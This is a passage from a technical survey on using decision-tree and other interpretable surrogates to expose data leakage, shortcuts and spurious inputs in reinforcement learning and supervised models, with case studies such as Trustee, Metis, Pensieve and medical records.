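2. Train a tree on the training part with CART.
3. Find the test cases in which the tree and the network disagree.
4. Add these cases to the data again, with the network's outputs as labels.

The fourth step resembles DAgger, but it duplicates difficult states instead of adding new ones, which gives them more weight in fitting later trees. On a classifier that needed a large tree, this cut the tree's size by about 20% and raised fidelity by two or three percentage points. It made no useful difference where a small tree was enough.

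After the inner loop, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it. An outer loop repeats the whole process $S$ times, which gives $S$ pruned trees. Trustee then measures how often each pair of trees gives the same output and returns the tree with the highest average agreement. For example, if tree A agrees with B on 95% of cases and with C on 93%, while B and C agree on 80%, Trustee returns A, whose average agreement is 94%.

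Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with $S = 10$, $N = 50$, $M = 30\%$ and a pruning setting of $k = 10$, so Trustee trains 500 trees and returns one. The researchers added the outer loop because results varied between single runs. When they ran the algorithm 50 times on one classifier without the outer loop, most of the trees agreed closely with the others, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

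Selecting the tree that agrees most with the others avoids returning an unusual one, but it can also discard evidence of a leak, because Trustee measures agreement by comparing the trees' outputs, not the inputs they use. Suppose a leaked input closely follows a legitimate one, and three of the ten trees split on the leaked input while seven split on the legitimate one. Their outputs may be nearly identical, and Trustee will probably return one of the seven. The other trees already exist, so checking which inputs they use takes little extra work.

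Trustee samples uniformly, so a state's weight depends on how often it occurs, regardless of how much the decision there matters. A Trustee tree is therefore more likely than a VIPER tree to reveal a leak that affects many unimportant decisions, and less likely to reveal one that matters in a few critical states. Uniform sampling also requires balanced data, so if the network nearly always chooses the same action, the analyst has to correct for this beforehand.

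### Pruning

A tree that closely imitates a neural network can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Jacobs and colleagues report one with 899 nodes for a classifier of network attacks. Any method of shrinking such a tree requires an assumption about which parts the reader doesn't need.

Metis uses cost-complexity pruning, which looks for the smaller version of the tree that minimises

$$C_\alpha = E + \alpha L,$$

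where $E$ is the tree's error and $L$ the number of leaves. A split survives only if it reduces the error by more than $\alpha$ for each leaf it adds. For the video player, Meng and colleagues pruned a tree of up to 1,000 leaves to 200, which cost less than 0.6% in performance. For AuTO, a system that schedules traffic in data centres, they kept 2,000 leaves for each of its two networks. Nobody will read 2,000 rules, but these trees also had to run in place of the networks. For the reader, Meng and colleagues drew only the top four layers of the video player's tree.

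Trustee's top-$k$ pruning keeps the $k$ branches that cover the most cases. Each branch is one complete rule, so with $k = 10$ a person has ten rules to read. Jacobs and colleagues compared the two methods on the attack classifier and found similar fidelity for the same number of branches. They prefer top-$k$ because the user sets the number of rules directly, whereas the effect of a given $\alpha$ is hard to predict.

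The two methods can still keep different rules. Suppose a tree covers 10,000 states. One split divides a group of 4,000 states in half and corrects 20 errors. Another separates 150 states in which the network uses a leaked input, and corrects an error in each. With $\alpha$ set at 100 errors per leaf, cost-complexity pruning removes the first split and keeps the second. Top-$k$ pruning with $k = 10$ removes the 150-state branch if ten others cover more states, and may keep both halves of the larger group.

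Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches mostly reflect accidents of the training data. That is often true, but if a network uses a faulty input only in unusual states, the evidence will also be in those branches. Before pruning the tree, an analyst can list every input it splits on, which takes a few seconds for a tree of any size. An input that should not be on the list is suspicious even if it affects very few states.

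### What to copy, and from which inputs

A tree fitted to the network's actions can only reveal inputs that change the action, while a tree fitted to its Q-values can also reveal inputs that change how much reward the network predicts. Suppose the length of stay has leaked into the records used to train a treatment policy. For patients with short stays, the Q-values of treating and waiting are 90 and 88, and for those with long stays they are 40 and 38. The network chooses treatment in both cases, so a tree fitted to its actions can predict them without the length of stay. A tree fitted to its Q-values would probably split on the length of stay first. The leak in the hockey data was found using a tree fitted to Q-values.

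A tree fitted to Q-values may reveal little about why the network prefers one action to another. In this example, the Q-values differ by 50 between patients but by only 2 between actions, so a tree trained to reduce squared error will use its splits on the difference between patients. Fitting the tree to the advantages, which leave out the value of the state, avoids this. For networks that output action probabilities, fitting the tree to those is a compromise, since they distinguish a near tie from a clear preference.

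The choice of inputs for the surrogate matters even more. If an analyst gives the tree only the columns that ought to matter, it cannot split on a leaked column. It will instead split on legitimate columns that correlate with the leak, and the resulting tree may look sensible. The surrogate therefore needs every input the network receives. It can also use quantities the network could compute from those inputs, such as the change in blood pressure since the last reading. Adding these often makes the tree smaller.

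Networks with internal memory pose a further problem because their output depends on earlier inputs that are no longer in the current state. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary tree cannot faithfully capture such a network. An analyst can add summaries of past inputs as extra columns, but has to guess what the network stores.

### Turning pixels into objects

A network that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixel values. A reader can't interpret a rule such as "pixel 4,512 is brighter than 80", so the surrogate needs named objects as inputs. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the position and motion of the ball and the paddle, although the network it copied received only images. These inputs make the tree readable, but they also limit what it can reveal. In the Atari experiments on causal confusion, the previous action appeared on the screen as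 a small number. A tree with inputs for only the ball and the paddle could never show that a network relied on this number.

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) extract the objects automatically. Their program halves the image's resolution and takes the most common colour as the background. It then joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into groups, called sprites. For each sprite, it records the position of the lowest, leftmost pixel and a velocity, which is the change in position since the previous frame. Since nobody chooses the objects by hand, a number on the screen would also become a sprite.

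In one study, researchers trained a network called Rainbow on 13 Atari games by reinforcement learning, then fitted an ordinary decision tree to its recorded actions in each game, without using DAgger. In cross-validation, agreement between the trees and the network ranged from 74% of frames in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. These figures may overstate agreement, because nearly identical successive frames can end up in both the training and test data. On five complete runs not used to fit the tree, agreement ranged from 58% in Boxing to almost 100% in Kung Fu Master. Even these runs differed from the training runs only in how long the player waited before starting.

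In a stricter test, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the network chose. The runs varied more, and cross-validation fidelity fell in most games. In the submarine game Seaquest, it fell from 93% to 66%, though the varied runs were also harder to copy because the network had learned to cope with the repeated actions.

Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that their program loses no information, since each image can be rebuilt from its sprites. A tree may still be unable to use that information, because it applies thresholds to single numbers and cannot directly express a relation such as "the opponent is to the player's left". Sieusahai and Guzdial suspect that this lack of relative positions explains the poor result in Boxing. The program can also produce false objects. In Breakout the ball and the paddle have the same colour, so when they touched, the program joined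 them into a new sprite, which the tree treated as a separate object. A reader who did not know how the program worked could mistake this for something the network had learned.

### Other kinds of readable model

Trees suit policies that resemble a set of rules. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree copied from a network performs poorly when it cannot approximate the network well. Other kinds of surrogate express different relationships, and each shows or hides an unwanted input differently.

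| Surrogate | What it consists of | How an unwanted input appears | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | Thresholds on single inputs | As a split | An input that closely follows one already in the tree |
| Oblique tree | Thresholds on weighted sums of inputs | As a weight within a sum | A small weight repeated in many sums |
| Linear model | One weight per input and action | As a large weight | An input that matters only in combination with another |
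| Additive model | One curve per input and action | As a curve that is not flat | The same, unless the model includes pairs of inputs |
| Short program | Formulas and conditions | As a variable in the code | Anything its building blocks cannot express |

An oblique tree helps when the decision depends on several inputs at once. A controller balancing a pole, for example, has to consider the pole's angle and speed of rotation together. The boundary between pushing left and pushing right is a slanted line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase of many splits. One oblique split can reproduce the line, but with 25 inputs each split may contain 25 weights. Related models called soft trees send each case down both branches in different proportions. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that soft trees are hard to follow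 and that, in earlier experiments, they performed much worse than the networks they copied. Their own "tree" is a diagram of the actions a policy is likely to take from one starting point. It helps someone decide whether to approve a plan but does not test inputs, so it would not reveal a leak.

Linear models are the simplest to check, since the reader can sort the inputs by weight after putting them on a common scale. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fit one to a reinforcement learning network in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*. Their method adjusts the weights to maximise

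$$J - \eta L,$$

where $J$ is the average advantage of the actions the linear model would choose, $L$ is the squared difference between its action probabilities and the network's, and $\eta$ sets the balance. The first term has the same purpose as VIPER's weighting. Their example is a trading system for which buying or not buying makes little difference most of the time, but matters a great deal when the price is about to jump. They report that the method can copy a network better than plain imitation, particularly in trading.

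Dispoto and colleagues emphasise that their method learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, which DAgger and VIPER cannot do. But the derivation assumes that the network produced those runs. Hospital records reflect treatment chosen by doctors, so a linear model fitted to them describes the network in the states that the doctors' treatment led to, which may differ from those the network's own treatment would produce.

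A linear model gives each input one fixed weight. If the video player's network used a leaked data rate only when the buffer was low, a linear model would average this into a modest weight. Meng and colleagues compared their trees with two methods that fit linear models to groups of similar states, using up to 50 groups. These methods mispredicted the network's choices 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as the trees did. An additive model removes one restriction by replacing each weight with a curve, so an input can matter at both extremes and not in between. With 25 inputs and six bitrates, the reader has 150 curves to examine.

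Programs can be shorter than any of these, because a single line can contain a ratio or a running average. Dispoto and colleagues describe one method, PIRL, as a relative of DAgger that produces a program instead of a tree. The analyst has to choose which operations the program can use, and Meng and colleagues rejected this approach because each networking system would need its own set. If the analyst leaves out an operation that the policy's shortcut depends on, they may not find the shortcut.

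For a policy with a few dozen named inputs, an ordinary decision tree is a reasonable first choice, and a linear model is a quick second check because it fails in different circumstances. If one model relies on an input that the other does not use, that input is worth investigating.

### Measuring fidelity

An analyst should measure fidelity on states that were not used to fit the tree, ideally from complete runs. If the tree and the network agree in 9,700 of 10,000 such states, fidelity is 97%. If the states are independent, the sampling error is only about a third of a percentage point either way. Fidelity is then a precise estimate of how often the two disagree, but it doesn't show in which states they do.

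The 300 disagreements might be spread along the tree's thresholds, where the network is close to switching actions, or they might all come from one situation. If the buffer holds less than two seconds in 3% of states, a tree could have 97% fidelity and still be wrong in all of those states, where the network's decisions determine whether playback stalls. The tree would then omit a leaked input that the network uses only in those states, and the overall fidelity would not reveal the omission.

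A high figure can also mean very little when one action dominates. If the network requests the top bitrate in 97% of states, a tree with no splits at all, which always requests the top bitrate, reaches 97%. Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which for each action combines precision (the share of the tree's choices of that action that match the network) and recall (the share of the network's choices of it that the tree reproduces):

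$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose there are only two actions. The tree without splits scores 0.98 on the common action and 0 on the rare one. The plain average of the two scores is 0.49, but weighting by how often each action occurs raises it to 0.96 and hides the tree's failure on the rare action. For continuous outputs they use $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the tree reproduces. $R^2$ can also be high overall but low in a small region.

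Fidelity also depends on how the analyst built and tested the tree. For the video player, Meng and colleagues report that Metis's tree matched the network in 84.3% of decisions, while Jacobs and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.99 for Trustee's tree. The two teams used different measures and procedures, so the figures don't show that one method is better. Metis's tree performed within 0.6% of the network despite their disagreements, presumably because most of these were between bitrates of similar value. Performance is therefore a poor substitute for fidelity when the analyst wants to know which inputs the network uses.

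A more informative report breaks the agreement rate down by action and type of state, and gives the average Q-value lost where the tree and the network differ. If there is an environment to run them in, it also compares the states that each visits. The analyst can then train a second small tree to predict which test states they disagree on. If the disagreements follow a pattern, such as occurring mostly when the buffer is low, the first tree has missed something systematic. Fitting a separate tree to those states may show which input the network is using there.

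## Reading the surrogate, and why it takes domain knowledge

A high-fidelity surrogate tree shows which inputs are associated with which of the network's actions, but not whether those inputs should matter. To judge that, a reader has to compare the tree's rules with what they know about the task and how the data were generated.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in a tree often come from leaked or spurious inputs, but each can also have a harmless cause.

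| What the reader sees | Fault that could cause it | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| One or two inputs decide most cases | A shortcut | The task is easy |
| An input has no plausible effect on the right action | A correlation that exists only in the training data | The input stands in for something real that nobody measured |
| A threshold has an odd value | A filled-in value or a code for missing data | CART puts thresholds between whatever cases it has |
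| A rule runs against accepted practice | Records that reverse cause and effect | Accepted practice is wrong |
| An expected input is absent | A leaked input makes it unnecessary | A related input takes its place, or pruning removed it |

Odd thresholds are easiest to recognise when the task is symmetrical. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a seven-node tree to a reinforcement learning policy that balances a pole on a cart. The tree pushes the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. Left and right are interchangeable, so mirror-image states should get opposite pushes. But the tree pushes left both when the pole has velocity 0.5 and angle −0.2 and in the mirror-image state, with velocity −0.5 and angle 0.2. The researchers watched an animation of the simulation and saw that the cart always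 began by moving left, so training had hardly covered the states in which it moves right.

An absent input is easier to miss because the reader has to remember what should be there, so it helps to write down the expected inputs before opening the tree. In the video player, a single past data rate is a noisy guide to the next one, so an engineer would expect the network to use several. If an indexing error gives the network the rate of the coming chunk, the older rates add little. The tree then splits on the buffer and the "last" data rate, which both look sensible, and the only clue is that the other seven rates never appear. That clue is weak, because a network trained without the error might also ignore the older rates if connection speeds change slowly.

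### Trustee's trust report

Trustee returns its tree in what Jacobs and colleagues call a trust report. The report shows the pruned tree and how many cases follow each branch, and the reader uses it to look for three kinds of problem.

To look for shortcuts, the reader counts the inputs the surrogate uses. If a few inputs are enough to reproduce most of the model's decisions, or all its decisions for one class, the model has often learned a shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues add that the problem may simply be easy and may not need machine learning.

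To look for spurious correlations, the analyst deletes the most important input from the data, retrains the model, extracts a new tree and repeats this several times. If accuracy hardly changes, the remaining inputs can substitute for the deleted ones, which Jacobs and colleagues take as a strong sign of spurious correlations. This check can give false positives because legitimate inputs are often redundant too. For example, a video player's last data rate can be roughly recovered from its last bitrate and download time. Retraining also produces a different network, so the analyst learns more about the data than about the original network.

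To check for out-of-distribution inputs, the reader plots the values of each input in the main branches and asks whether real systems produce such values.

The attack classifier whose full tree had 899 nodes shows how the checks work together. It was a random forest, trained by supervised learning on artificial network traffic that included 13 kinds of attack. After the surrogate tree was pruned to three branches, its first split picked out every case of one attack, Heartbleed, by the size of the largest packet that the server sent back. A security expert could find this reasonable, because in a Heartbleed attack the attacker asks a server to return more data than the attacker sent, and the server makes up the difference from its own memory.

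When Jacobs and colleagues removed this input, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The plots showed that both inputs took unusual values in the Heartbleed cases, so the researchers examined the raw recordings. Whoever generated the attacks had never closed the connection between messages, which inflated both values. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks, closing the connection between messages, and the forest detected none of them.

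The tree gave a clue in this case, but the explanation came from the recordings. Jacobs and colleagues write that the report is generally not enough for a diagnosis. They say that they have not automated this step and that it requires an expert who knows the learning problem well.

### Why the tree cannot settle the matter

CART does not use column names or information about when the values were recorded. Shuffling the column names would produce the same tree with different labels.

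Suppose the tree for a treatment policy begins with the rule "if blood pressure is at most 65, give the drug". The rule is sound if the blood pressure column holds the last reading before the doctor's decision, but it relies on leaked data if the column holds an average that includes later readings. The tree can be identical in both cases, with the same threshold and fidelity. A strong, clean split does not distinguish them either, because the network should rely heavily on a good predictor, and a leaked input is usually an excellent one. Using more data or fitting a more faithful tree would only give a more precise description of the same rule.

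### Knowing the field and knowing the data

Outside knowledge comes in two kinds. One is knowledge of what could cause what in the field, such as whether a drug raises blood pressure. A doctor usually has this. The other is knowledge of how each column in the data was produced, including who or what measured it, when, and what the code writes if the value is missing. The programmer who extracted the records has this kind.

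A reader can sometimes recognize a leak from the feature's name alone. Bastani and colleagues (2017) trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as an input. They then extracted ten surrogate trees of seven nodes each, using different random splits of the data. The leaked input appeared in all ten trees and at the top of six. Anyone who understood the prediction task would reject this input, because it nearly gives away the answer. Even so, a reader who looked only at the first split would have missed it in four trees. Because the researchers planted the leak themselves, the experiment shows that a tree can display a leak but doesn't establish that an unprompted reader would notice it.

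Interpreting a diabetes example took more domain knowledge. In their companion paper, Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if the patient had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended ways to lower their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one.

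Medical knowledge was enough to see that the rule was odd, but explaining it required knowing how a diagnosis gets into a record. A clinic that followed the forest's predictions would withdraw preventive care from patients who were at low risk only because of that care. None of the inputs in this part of the tree ranked among the forest's 40 most influential, so someone reading an ordinary importance ranking would probably have missed them.

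The history of the data can also explain why an expected input is missing. A doctor would expect a diabetes model to use a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, but the diagnosis never appeared in the trees for this healthcare provider. Only 1% of the provider's patients had it on record, compared with 10% at another provider.

In some cases, knowledge of the field is almost no help. Jacobs and colleagues examined a supervised model that classified network traffic from 4,480 inputs, each representing one bit of the first five packets in a connection. Each input is 0 or 1, the bit's value, or −1 if the bit is missing. One branch of the surrogate tree identified port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services, by checking whether an option bit in the second packet was at most −0.5. A network engineer would know of no reason for this bit to reveal a scan. Someone who knows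 how the inputs are coded can see that only a missing bit falls below −0.5, so the rule tests whether there was a second packet. In the training data, most scans consisted of a single packet. On a university network, most scans had a second packet, and the model found only one scan in seven.

The same tree separated attacks from normal traffic by the time-to-live field, a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. The researchers found the reason in the description of how the data set was made. All the attacks came from machines outside the network and all the normal traffic from machines inside it. The attacking machines also ran operating systems that start the counter at different values, so the model could tell one kind of attack from another.

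For any input in a tree, a reader should know when its value becomes available and what the column contains when there is no measurement. If nobody on the project knows, the analyst has to check the code or the raw records, even if the input looks sensible.

### Jumps at filled-in values

Filled-in values leave some of the clearest traces of a data set's history. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found several by training additive models directly on hospital records. These models were not surrogates, because there was no network to imitate, but people read them in much the same way. If $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, the model is

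$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk.

One curve showed how predicted risk varied with the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Values near 1,000 are healthy and low values are dangerous. Predicted risk fell as the ratio rose, as it should, except for a sudden dip at about 323, where it was as low as for patients with healthy lungs. The dip came from the way missing values had been filled in, and nothing in physiology explains it. 60% of the patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had given them the average of the others, 323.6. Doctors often skip the test when a quick fingertip reading suggests that a patient has enough oxygen, so most of these patients were healthy. The model correctly gave them a low risk, but it also underestimated the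 risk for patients whose measured ratio was 323. This hardly affected its accuracy, because the healthy patients far outnumbered the others at that value.

In a second data set, on pneumonia, heart rate was missing for 91% of the patients and coded as zero. No recorded rates fell between 38 and 125, a range that includes every normal pulse, probably because staff wrote down only abnormal ones. The model gave its lowest risk to patients with a heart rate of zero and a raised risk to anyone in the normal range. A doctor would immediately see that this is absurd, and a programmer who knew that zero meant a missing value would see why it happened. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

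Chen and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their program measures how sharply each curve bends at every point, picks out the most extreme 5% or so, and flags the input if one of these points is at the column's average. It flagged four of 13 inputs, including one whose spike the researchers had not spotted by eye. An analyst can do something similar with a tree by comparing every threshold with the column's mean, median and codes for missing data. A dip at 323.6 would appear as two thresholds very close together, one on either side of that value.

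This works only when many patients receive the same value. More advanced methods estimate a separate value for each patient from the other measurements. When Chen and colleagues used two of these methods on the P/F ratio, the estimates were too low, and the healthy patients were spread among those with poor lungs. The curve then understated the risk across most of the range from 0 to 800, with no single spike. To notice the error, a reader would have to know how sick patients with a given P/F ratio are.

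### Whether people notice faults they do not suspect

In most of these examples, the readers were researchers looking for faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people have no particular fault in mind. They trained supervised image classifiers on pictures altered so that a visible mark or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They called a network spurious if adding this signal to other pictures changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

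The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw either its predictions alone or its predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects the output. Influence functions find the training pictures that contributed most to a prediction. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

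| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people to reject the network. The only rating below 3 came from people who had both the warning and TCAV, which tests a concept only if the user thinks of it. With influence functions, people also gave the normal network a 3, so they may just have become more doubtful in general.

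The results may not carry over to trees. A highlighted picture explains one case, whereas a tree lists by name the inputs it uses across all cases, so trees might give better results when the inputs have meaningful names. The experiment did not include trees or policies.

Experiments with trees have mostly used easier tasks. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about surrogates. On one question about which conditions applied to a group of patients, 91% answered correctly with a tree, compared with 65% with a list of rules. In another question, the researchers told the students that the pole-balancing policy's action should not depend on the cart's position and asked whether the tree met this requirement. The students had to read the tree correctly, but they did not have to work out the requirement from the physics.

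More recent work on reinforcement learning has not closed this gap. *ReShap* (2026) includes a human study with four questions about a decision tree, each giving values for inputs such as "Feature 2" and "Feature 12". These questions test whether people can follow a tree, but not whether they can recognise an implausible input, because the inputs are identified only by number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a more relevant task, in which 70 people who are not AI experts, 37 of them with explanations, try to identify what caused an agent to fail. But these participants already know that something went wrong, while the reader of a surrogate usually has a network with excellent scores. A study that gave domain experts surrogates of policies with and without planted faults, without telling them which were which, would settle the question.

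### When an odd rule is right

A reader who rejects every surprising rule will also discard anything the network has learned that experts don't know. It can be hard to tell such discoveries from mistakes, as a study of low blood pressure in intensive care shows. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) grouped similar moments in patients' records and kept 19 groups in which doctors had chosen different treatments. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning to choose the best treatment for each group. The resulting policy was readable without a surrogate.

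For one group with slightly low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment, although doctors often gave drugs. The team found this plausible because the patients' other measurements were not worrying. Two versions also recommended no treatment for the groups with the lowest blood pressure. The team suggested that these patients may have been beyond help, so the policy estimated little benefit from any treatment, and called for further investigation. The same recommendation would also result if doctors chose to treat the patients who looked worst, judging by signs that the records do not capture, because a useful treatment would then look useless.

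*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, an editorial by several of Trustee's developers (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), proposes using surrogate trees as a "co-pilot" to help experts learn from such rules. An expert thoroughly investigates a rule that looks suspicious and adds it to the field's knowledge if it proves sound. The editorial gives no example of a rule that turned out to be sound.

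The findings of Willinger and colleagues suggest that faults are more common than discoveries, at least in networking. They examined nine models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023, all with nearly perfect reported scores, and found none that they would trust outside its original setting. They traced every fault to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. The sample was informal, and they point out that their work has focused mainly on supervised learning. The video player's network is the only reinforcement learning policy among the nine. So the result does not give a general rate of faults, but it is a good reason to check an odd rule before believing it.

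Finding the same rule in a second data set is weak confirmation if both data sets were collected in the same way. The rule that unrelated diagnoses lower the risk of diabetes appeared at both healthcare providers, because patients at both get diagnoses by visiting doctors. A better check uses data collected differently, for instance from a screening programme that examines everyone.

### Language models as readers

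Large language models have read far more medicine and network engineering than any one analyst, so they are obvious candidates for part of this work. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, reported that language models can describe, interpret and debug additive models. Their tool, TalkToEBM, gives a language model the curves and asks for anything surprising. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) notes that nobody had checked whether those surprises hold in new patients. Its experiment plants flaws in clinical prediction models and lets a language model query their predictions. A program then scores the answers and compares them with the results of methods that use no language model. Because the flaws are known, hits and false alarms can be counted.

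A language model may explain a system's behaviour as sensible when it is not. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2025) used DAgger to fit trees to simulated rescue agents, which followed hand-written rules rather than policies learned by reinforcement. It then asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to explain individual actions. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared it at once to reach victims. In situations where both types would act alike, GPT-4 tended to explain the action as an attempt to rescue someone. It identified the exploring agent's strategy in none of 20 cases when given only examples of the agent's behaviour, but in 90% when given the rules that led to the action in the tree. With the rules, it also usually recognised an agent that followed a fixed route and ignored victims.

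This is a strong argument for giving a language model the surrogate itself. Without it, the model may invent a plausible reason for an action that really depends on a leak. People are unlikely to catch the mistake. The 29 participants in the same study could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, and some liked explanations they knew did not match the agent's strategy. A language model's explanations can also do harm by increasing people's trust in a faulty system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding such explanations to charts of how an AI system made its decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about a third of a point and their trust in the system by about a quarter of a point.

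Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4 and should easily flag many of the implausible inputs in this section, such as nail infections in a diabetes model. But they can't determine from the tree alone that 323.6 is an average or that the "last" data rate belongs to the next chunk, because the tree doesn't show how its inputs were produced. A language model's training data may include descriptions of the faults in a well-known public data set, but it won't include any for a hospital's private records. The model needs the code that built the columns, the documentation and some of the raw data. It can then trace each input in the tree to the line of code that produced it and report when the value became available. A person can check the answer by running that line on a few records.

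## What surrogates have revealed in deep reinforcement learning systems

The clearest case of a surrogate exposing data leakage in a reinforcement learning system is the hockey network from *Cracking the Black Box*, where the tree's splits on event duration led to the leak's discovery. The hockey experts knew enough about the game to question the splits, and the researchers knew how their code produced the duration column, so neither group could easily have found the leak alone.

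Researchers have also fitted interpretable models to reinforcement learning networks that run a video player, play Atari games and control a heating system. These models revealed one clear spurious input, in Pong. In the other systems, they showed which inputs the network relied on, and sometimes how to improve or simplify it, but revealed no data leakage.

### The video player's last bitrate

Meng and colleagues built Metis's tree from the trained network that the developers of the video player Pensieve had released. They ran it on 250 recordings of mobile connections and 205 of American broadband. The top two layers of the tree sort states into four groups by the bitrate of the last chunk. Lower layers split on the buffer, the latest data rate and the latest download time. Hand-written players usually start with the buffer or a forecast of the data rate, so Meng and colleagues considered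 this order new knowledge.

The last bitrate is a valid input for the video player's policy because the reward penalises every jump in quality, so the best choice depends on the previous one. It would look suspicious to a reader who knows the experiments on imitation learning, since it is the policy's own previous action, and networks that copied human drivers failed by repeating that kind of input. The tree does not show the reward formula, so an engineer has to know the formula already to see why the input is valid.

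Meng and colleagues used the split as a hint for redesigning the network. They fed the last bitrate directly into the output layer, where it could affect the choice more easily, and retrained the network. The new network scored 5.1% higher on average on the test connections. It also reached the old network's score 550,000 training rounds sooner, which saved 23 hours on their machines. Both designs can represent the same policies, so the gain came from easier training. The 5.1% gain is sizeable because Pensieve's developers had estimated that the original was only 9.6% to 14.3% short of the best possible choices made with hindsight.

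The experiment compared only two networks, so it can't show whether feeding the last bitrate straight to the output helped more than doing the same with another input would have. Feeding the buffer level straight to the output might also have helped.

A year earlier, *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) had found the important input in the same network without a tree. It used LIME, a local method that fits a small linear model around one decision at a time. On average over 6,816 decisions, the last bitrate received 37.7% of the weight, the buffer 18.4%, the latest data rate 15.4% and the data rate before that only 2.8%. When Dethise and colleagues replaced every input except the top three with its average value, the network's scores stayed very close to those it achieved with all 25 inputs.

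The released network hardly uses the older data rates, so a tree that omits them would be very weak evidence of the hypothetical indexing error described earlier.

Some of the network's behavior remained unexplained. The latest data rate had little influence on decisions when it was between 1,000 and 1,600 kilobits per second, although a good player should take it into account at every speed. Dethise and colleagues suggested that the network might treat a rate in this range as the default and adjust its decisions only for other values, but they could not confirm this.

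### Two bitrates the network avoids

Pensieve can choose from six bitrates, but when Dethise and colleagues counted its choices over the test connections, they found that it almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850 kilobits per second. Connection speeds did not explain this, because many of the connections ran at speeds for which one of these two bitrates would have been suitable. The network chose 750 kilobits per second 47% of the time and the top bitrate 3% of the time.

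Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern and explained why it should worry a network engineer. Poor connections can make the highest bitrate rare, and good ones can make the lowest rare, but neither should eliminate a bitrate in the middle. They ran the player on simulated connections with a constant speed. On a link of 3,000 kilobits per second, which can carry video at about 2,850, the best policy is to request 2,850 every time. The neural network did so in 0.4% of its decisions and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Three hand-written players settled on 2,850 and scored higher.

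The tree reproduced the network's fault, switching back and forth just as the network did. An engineer could have noticed the fault by checking the tree's leaves for missing outputs, but the counts had already revealed it, and the constant-speed test made it obvious. Both checks are easier than fitting a surrogate.

The two teams disagree about how much the network's neglect of some bitrates matters. Dethise and colleagues found that the network's average reward was always less than 0.15 per chunk below that of an ideal player that could match any connection speed exactly, and the gap was no larger near the neglected bitrates than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues called the policy suboptimal. Both can be right, because under the reward formula the average penalty per chunk depends on how long the network stays at each bitrate. One round trip between 1,850 and 4,300 incurs 4.9 in penalties for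 jumps, which is about 0.12 per chunk if the trip takes 40 chunks and 0.49 if it takes ten. Even a shortfall of 0.15 is about 5% of the 2.85 that the steady policy receives on this link.

They also offer different explanations. Dethise and colleagues suspect that a penalty in the training method leads the network to use fewer actions. Meng and colleagues suspect that training reinforced four actions that worked fairly well and dropped the other two. They point out that the network did not strongly favour any one bitrate on the constant link. This was unusual, since Dethise and colleagues found that the network gave one bitrate a probability above 95% in 77% of all decisions. On either explanation, the fault lies in the training process and not in a leaked or spurious input, so the list of inputs in a tree would not have helped to find it.

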